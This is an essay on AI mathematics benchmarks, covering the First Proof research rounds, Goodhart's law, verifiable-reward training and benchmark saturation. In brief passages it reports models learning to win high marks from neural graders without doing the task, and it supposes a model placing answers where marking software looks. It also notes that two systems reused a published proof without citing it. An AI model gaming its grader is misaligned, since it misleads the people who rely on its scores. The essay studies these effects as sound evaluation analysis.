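The main doubt is whether contest skill carries over to research. *First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, calls contest questions "an artificial domain" that doesn't reflect how researchers do creative mathematics. A contest problem has a short solution that the organisers already know, and contestants know it exists. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or provable with current methods.

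For the second First Proof round, in June 2026, mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research. They had solved each problem in at most eight pages but hadn't published the solutions. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Two or three expert referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Abouzaid and colleagues counted a solution as passing if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

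| System | Main model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, though Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved the problem. Technical faults also affected Momus. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven because some answers were borderline.

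No person attempted all ten problems, although Nature's headline was *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Contributors solved the problems they submitted, and the organisers accepted only solved problems, so the human score was bound to be perfect. Most mathematicians would probably find nearly all the problems outside their own field very hard. The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The organisers didn't screen the problems against people in the same way.

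The contributors' estimates of how much work a problem takes allow a better comparison.

| Problem | Estimated human effort | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
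| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Human effort was a poor guide to how hard the problems were for AI. By that measure problem 4 was among the easier ones, yet no system made substantial progress on it. Two systems solved problem 6, which ranked as the hardest, with proofs that the referees judged essentially flawless. None of the four systems solved problem 8, although its contributors expected an advanced graduate student to be able to.

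These estimates are rough, and some include time that people spent on dead ends. Three of the systems also used the same main model, so their results are hardly independent. Still, the mismatch is large. A plausible explanation comes from Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, though they weren't clearly harder.

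Problem 2 fits this explanation. Its author, Richard Schwartz, wrote it as a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved after working on it off and on for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof. Some reused his terms and even his labels, and two didn't cite his paper. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do the same fairly quickly. The systems' success shows that they can find and adapt a difficult argument, which is useful in research, but it doesn't show that they could have invented it.

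Scores can also depend on stamina. Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that one AI solution used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. A long calculation can put off a person who knows how to do it, while a model can keep going as long as someone pays for the computing.

ProofCouncil also found a new argument for problem 5 and proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had, which is hard to explain as copying. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

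The third round, in October, had ten new problems and five systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize. Siege attempted only five problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring had changed. For the same reason, ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine isn't an exact measure of progress.

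Humanize solved none of the ten research problems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). This result is especially useful for judging contest scores because Humanize's base model, which the paper lists as Kimi K3, had reached gold-level scores on the 2026 IMO problems in two outside tests. One of those tests, Cline's, counted only the model's best attempts.

### Long-open theorems

First Proof used problems that people had already solved, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was also solving open problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this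 level.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the release included proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space is needed to turn a needle through many different directions. By early December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean and passed its checks in under 48 hours, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

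These results show that AI systems can do more than rearrange familiar contest tricks. They can also do mathematics that nobody has done before, such as proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. It was reasonable to doubt this in 2025, when companies' best-known results were on problems written for school students.

A more modest objection still holds, which is that a contest score is a poor guide to how well a particular model will do at research. Kimi K3 is one example, and GPT-6 Astra is another. GPT-6 Astra's research results varied enormously with the choice of problems. It solved seven of ten in First Proof's third round, but only 3% of the 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The other four models in that test solved none. Each model had a budget of $300 per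 problem and had to write its proofs in Lean.

A model can have great ability and still solve only a small share of the open problems it is given. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which fully solved roughly 6% of them. A mathematician who solved that many open problems would be the most productive in history. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an earlier system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%.

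Contest scores alone couldn't have shown that AI would go on to prove major theorems. A model with a gold medal at the 2025 IMO could still have stalled on anything without a short, known solution. To find out, someone had to give the models research problems. The contests had also become too easy to separate the best systems. Two models with full marks on the same olympiad could still differ greatly on harder problems.

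Even the research results cover only part of what mathematicians do. First Proof, OpenAI's release and the Erdős benchmark all started from questions that people had already stated. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

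## What happens when the test becomes the target

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had made their targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, discussed these breakdowns at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that July and said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

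Goodhart didn't intend this as a scientific law. In his account, republished as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more people expect every student to get one.

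A real pattern can break down when people act on it. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Similarly, a high AIME score is good evidence that a student can do mathematics, given how students usually get one, but a model may have got its score in a different way.

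### Four ways a score can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score includes some luck. Suppose that 80% of the variance in systems' scores reflects differences in ability, and the other 20% reflects luck, such as whether the problems happened to suit a system. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, then, measuring from the average,

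expected ability = 0.8 × score.

A system chosen for scoring two standard deviations above average should therefore be about 1.6 above average in ability, on the same scale. The other 0.4 was probably luck. The system should score about 1.6 on a new paper of the same kind, even though nobody cheated and it hasn't got worse.

Noise in test scores is a mild problem when very large errors are rare, because the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the test is can correct for it with Bayes' rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in ability, a higher score among the top scorers can indicate lower ability.

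Memorisation can cause errors like this. Suppose 1,000 systems take a test, and ten systems of average ability score 100% because they trained on its problems. If only five others score above 95%, two-thirds of the systems above 95% are average. Someone looking for an able system would do better to pick one that scored 93%.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. An AIME problem might ask how many whole numbers below a million have some property. A student with three hours for 15 problems can't check a million cases by hand, so a correct answer is good evidence that the student found a shorter method. A computer can check them all in a second, so the same answer from a system that can run code is much weaker evidence that it found one.

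Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score by changing something other than the ability it is supposed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests on which the same students tend to do well, partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill, scores on one test will probably become a worse guide to scores on the other. A model that learns to put its answers where the marking software checks for them will likewise do better on every final-answer test without knowing any more mathematics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but training a model to write more won't necessarily make its answers more informative.

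Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Readers of a leaderboard want to know which model is best, but a company that wants to top it can train its model on the test problems, or test ten versions and announce only the best score.

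### Training with an answer key

Goodhart's law matters especially for mathematics tests because developers now train models with almost the same procedure they use to test them. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though it credits earlier work with using the idea for mathematics. The model gets a fixed reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, and nothing otherwise.

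*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. One step of the training works as follows:

1. The program selects 32 problems with known answers.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each, or 512 in total.
3. For a mathematics problem, software finds the final answer in each solution, which the model has to write in a set format such as a box, and compares it with the key.
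4. A matching answer earns a reward. The model also earns a separate reward for laying out its response in the required format.
5. The program compares each solution's reward with the average for the 16 solutions to that problem.
6. It adjusts the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once.

The comparison in the fifth step uses the formula

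advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions have the right answer, and count only the correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

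DeepSeek thought it safer to check answers against a key than to have another neural network grade the solutions, because a key is harder to exploit. Its researchers had observed that models in large-scale training learn to get high marks from such graders without doing the task well.

During 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

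Training problems often come from the same contests as the test problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems that includes the AIMEs from 1984 to 2023. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains models on this collection and tests them on the AIMEs from 2024 to 2026. It uses the same marking program for training and testing.

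Another collection, DAPO-Math-17K, resembles the AIME even more closely. According to *Re²* (2026), its 17,000 problems come from contests and the Art of Problem Solving website, and all have integer answers so that software can mark them reliably. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on the same collection and tests on a recent AIME. It describes the collection as questions from all past AIMEs plus some artificial ones, but the AIME has produced only about 1,000 problems, so most of the 17,000 must come from elsewhere.

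| | During training | During an AIME test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Earlier contests | A recent contest |
| Answer | Usually a number in a box | A whole number in a box |
| Marking | Software compares the answer with a key | Software compares the answer with a key |
| Credit for reasoning | None | None |
| Use of the marks | To change the model | To report its score |

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's average reward is the share of problems it solves on a single attempt. Researchers report the same score for the AIME, usually calling it pass@1. Training therefore directly raises the same measure that the benchmark uses, though on different problems.

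Training on contest problems is closer to revising for an exam than to cheating, since *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* keeps its test problems separate from its training problems. But students learn most of their mathematics in courses with other aims, and few students get immediate marks on thousands of contest problems. A high AIME score is therefore less surprising from a model trained this way than from a student, and it is weaker evidence that the model can do anything else.

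### Answer boxes around proofs

Some early reasoning models kept responding as they had in training when the task changed. Most problems on the 2025 USAMO had no final answer to report, but Petrov and colleagues found that many models consistently boxed one anyway. On problem 5, QwQ boxed 2 because it wrongly assumed that the answer had to be a single whole number.

An unnecessary box around the final answer does no harm to a correct proof. The models had a more serious habit of checking a few small cases, noticing a pattern and asserting that it always held. On a problem that asks only for a number, such a guess is often right, and training would reward it as much as a complete argument. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem.

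Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answers to the training method. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without that method. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to leave out the box in final-answer tests, which also suggests that not every model trained to reason developed the same behavior.

### From low scores to full marks

In under two years, the leading models went from failing most AIME problems to solving nearly all of them. In the table below, the scores on the 2024 exam come from *DeepSeek-R1*, GPT-5's score comes from Balunovic and colleagues, and GPT-5.2's comes from Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. The last row is MathArena's result from 2026.

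| Model | Released | AIME paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2024 | 9.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2024 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2024 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2025 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2025 | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2026 | 97% |

The models came out after the papers they were tested on, and contamination probably raised many scores on the 2024 paper. But the change since GPT-4o is far too large for contamination to explain.

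Scores near 100% barely separate the best models. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-5.2 0.3 points above GPT-5 Codex, which scored 98.7%, but that gap is less than a tenth of a problem on a 30-problem exam. The top three models on its list all date from 2025, although it has since tested many stronger ones on other tests. Presumably it stopped running this one because it could no longer rank the best models.

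The Rasch model, which predicts the chance of solving a problem from the gap between ability and difficulty, shows why a score levels off even if ability keeps rising. On a test of 30 equally hard problems, a system whose ability rises from the level of the problems to one unit above it raises its expected score from 50% to 73%, or about seven more problems. Going from four units above the problems to five raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about a third of a problem.

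The last gains before a test is saturated often come from greater reliability. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 69% on the hardest AIME problems, but Epoch AI points out that it solved each of them at least once in four attempts. To reach 100%, it mainly had to be more consistent on problems it could already solve.

AI systems went from solving almost none of the problems in PutnamBench to solving all of them in about the same time. The benchmark consists of Putnam problems from 1962 onwards that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin translated into formal languages, including Lean. Tsoukalas (2024) announced it as a hard open challenge in *PutnamBench* and later posted updates in the same discussion. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) describes the system that eventually solved every problem.

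| Date | Best result in Lean | System | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 of 640 | Best of several early methods | Tsoukalas |
| March 2025 | 8 of 657 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | Tsoukalas |
| Later in 2025 | 462 of 660 | Hilbert | Logical Intelligence |
| Later in 2025 | 500 of 660 | Aleph | Logical Intelligence |
| 22 December 2025 | 637 of 672 | Aleph | Logical Intelligence |
| 6 January 2026 | 668 of 672 | Aleph | Logical Intelligence |
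| 25 August 2026 | 672 of 672 | Aleph | Logical Intelligence |

The early scores made models look worse at mathematics than they were. One of the easiest problems, from the 1988 Putnam, is to show that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive whole numbers. If the number is ab, with a and b both at least 2, then x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 work, because

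(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.

In examples that Tsoukalas posted in March 2025, four general-purpose models all found this substitution, but Lean rejected all four proofs, mostly because of errors in how the models had written them. When another participant let one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use Lean while it worked, it produced a correct proof. Part of the later rise on PutnamBench therefore came from models learning to write Lean and correct their errors, a useful skill that Putnam contestants don't need.

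The perfect score also took a lot of computing. Aleph took about six hours per problem on average, and its longest proof took more than 69 hours. Logical Intelligence first allowed $100 per problem, then retried the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and allowed another $500 for each of the last few. The total cost was about $49,700, or an average of $74 per problem. This includes failed attempts, except those made before a faulty problem was corrected.

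Aleph found 28 problems, about 4% of the collection, where the Lean statement didn't match the English one. People at Logical Intelligence checked its corrections, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all of them. Proving one of the uncorrected Lean statements would not have solved the intended problem, so a perfect score on the original files would have overstated how many of the intended problems had been solved.

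### Learning the test or learning mathematics

These rising scores have two possible explanations. Developers may have taught their systems the test, including its format, its usual tricks and some of its problems. Or the systems may have become better at mathematics in general, until the tests had no problems hard enough to challenge them. The two explanations predict different results on other kinds of problems.

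| Kind of problem | If systems learned the test | If systems learned mathematics | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers of the same kind | A drop if they memorised problems, but not if they learned the usual tricks | Scores stay high | Some drop on the 2025 AIME, but very high scores by 2026 |
| Written proofs | Poor results without training on proofs | Good results, perhaps after some practice | Poor results in early 2025, near-perfect ones from the best models in 2026 |
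| Unfamiliar or open problems | Almost no success | Some success, even without a standard method | Several important theorems, but very uneven results between models |

A new exam can rule out memorised solutions, as the 2025 Putnam did for Axiom's system. But a model could do well on a new AIME because it was trained on thousands of similar problems. A model's score on a new exam in a familiar format is therefore poor evidence of whether its skill is narrow or general.

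Proof contests gave clearer evidence in early 2025. Models that did very well on the AIME scored almost zero on the USAMO, as one would expect if they had mainly learned to find final answers. A year later, the best models had near-perfect USAMO scores, which shows that they had learned to do more than that. But by then developers such as DeepSeek had begun training models on proofs, so proof contests had become targets too.

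That makes the high proof scores less surprising, but they are still meaningful. A model can sometimes reach the right number by a shortcut, without a proof, but it can't correctly prove a new theorem that way. If training for the USAMO teaches a model to write correct proofs for new olympiad problems, the model has learned the mathematics that the USAMO is meant to test. It remains uncertain how far this skill extends.

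PutnamBench is weaker evidence because its problems are old and many of their solutions are public. Tsoukalas's team left proofs out to limit the risk of models training on them, but models could still have learned the ordinary written solutions. Ralph Furman, a participant in the discussion, suspected that the 1988 problem was in the models' training data. He reworded it and removed its name, and most of the models he tried still reasoned their way to the answer. This was an informal test of one easy problem, but the result doesn't look like simple recall.

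The results on open problems are the best evidence that some systems have learned mathematics. Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof. There was no answer key, and practice on problems with integer answers would not have been enough to produce the proof. However, Kimi K3's gold-level olympiad scores didn't carry over to First Proof's research problems.

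In early 2025, it was fair to say that most reasoning models had learned the test. That no longer describes the best ones, but it is still reasonable to suspect it of a new model known only for its AIME score.

Another possibility is that this kind of training brings out a model's existing abilities more than it adds new knowledge. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence for this from Morris and colleagues. The training method also gives some reason to expect this. A model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its solutions are wrong, so it has to solve the problem occasionally before training can make it do so more often. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt will get at least one of its 16 solutions right about 15% of the times the problem comes up.

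But models can still acquire new abilities gradually. A model that learns to solve easier problems more reliably may begin to solve harder ones, which can then provide rewards too. Going from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it nearly every time is also a large improvement for the user, even if the model has learned no new mathematics.

### What testers can do

The simplest response is to stop using a test once the best models get nearly full marks. Balunovic and colleagues tried Kangaroo, a well-known mathematics contest, and left it out of MathArena because models had saturated it. Retiring a test stops people from reading too much into tiny differences in scores, but it interrupts the record of progress, since scores on the new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. A test that is too easy for the best models can still be useful for weaker ones.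 *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* reports a score of 61.9% on the 2024 AIME, which leaves plenty of room to see whether a change in the training method helps.

Keeping problems secret makes it much harder to train on them, but developers can still train on similar problems. If they are allowed to take the test repeatedly, they can also choose the version of a model that scores best. Outsiders can't check the results, so a secret test is most convincing when an independent group runs it, limits the number of attempts and publishes every score.

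New contest papers are easier to check and come with students' scores, but a single AIME is too short to measure ability precisely. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* combines three years of AIME problems. For a model that solves half the problems, this cuts the standard error from about 9 percentage points to about 5, though the older problems are more likely to be in a model's training data. New AIMEs also resemble old ones, so they provide little evidence of whether a model has learned anything beyond that style of problem.

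Harder problems leave more room for improvement. The Lean project runs lean-eval, a public benchmark of difficult theorems. Anyone can propose new problems, and the organisers want ones that are hard but usually already solved, preferably with a published solution in ordinary mathematical language. A published solution helps them check that a problem is sound, but a model may have been trained on it. By September 2026, Axiom's prover had solved 264 of the problems, according to Lean.

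Harder tests also make comparisons with students less meaningful. Hardly any undergraduate could attempt a research problem outside the syllabus, so a model's success on one can't show whether it would do better than a class on a course examination. The UCL papers are much easier than lean-eval but better for comparing models with students, provided the examiners write new questions and mark both the same way.

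Reporting several measures is probably the most useful response, because the claim then doesn't depend on one kind of test. It also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each of four tests, as in the earlier example, and the tests' errors are independent. Ability then accounts for about 94% of the variance in their average. A system that scores two standard deviations above average on the combined measure should be about 1.9 above average in ability, compared with 1.6 for the same result on a single test.

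But the four tests must have different weaknesses. If all four marked only final answers, they would all reward lucky guesses, and averaging the scores wouldn't remove that advantage. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that using several measures leads to similar problems to using one. If everyone ranks models by the same combined score, developers can aim at that score instead.

It is therefore better to publish the separate results as well as any average. GPT-5.5's scores on MathArena's final-answer problems, the 2026 USAMO and the test with false statements average 87.4%. A reader can't tell from that average that the model is excellent at proving olympiad problems but much less reliable at noticing when a statement can't be proved.
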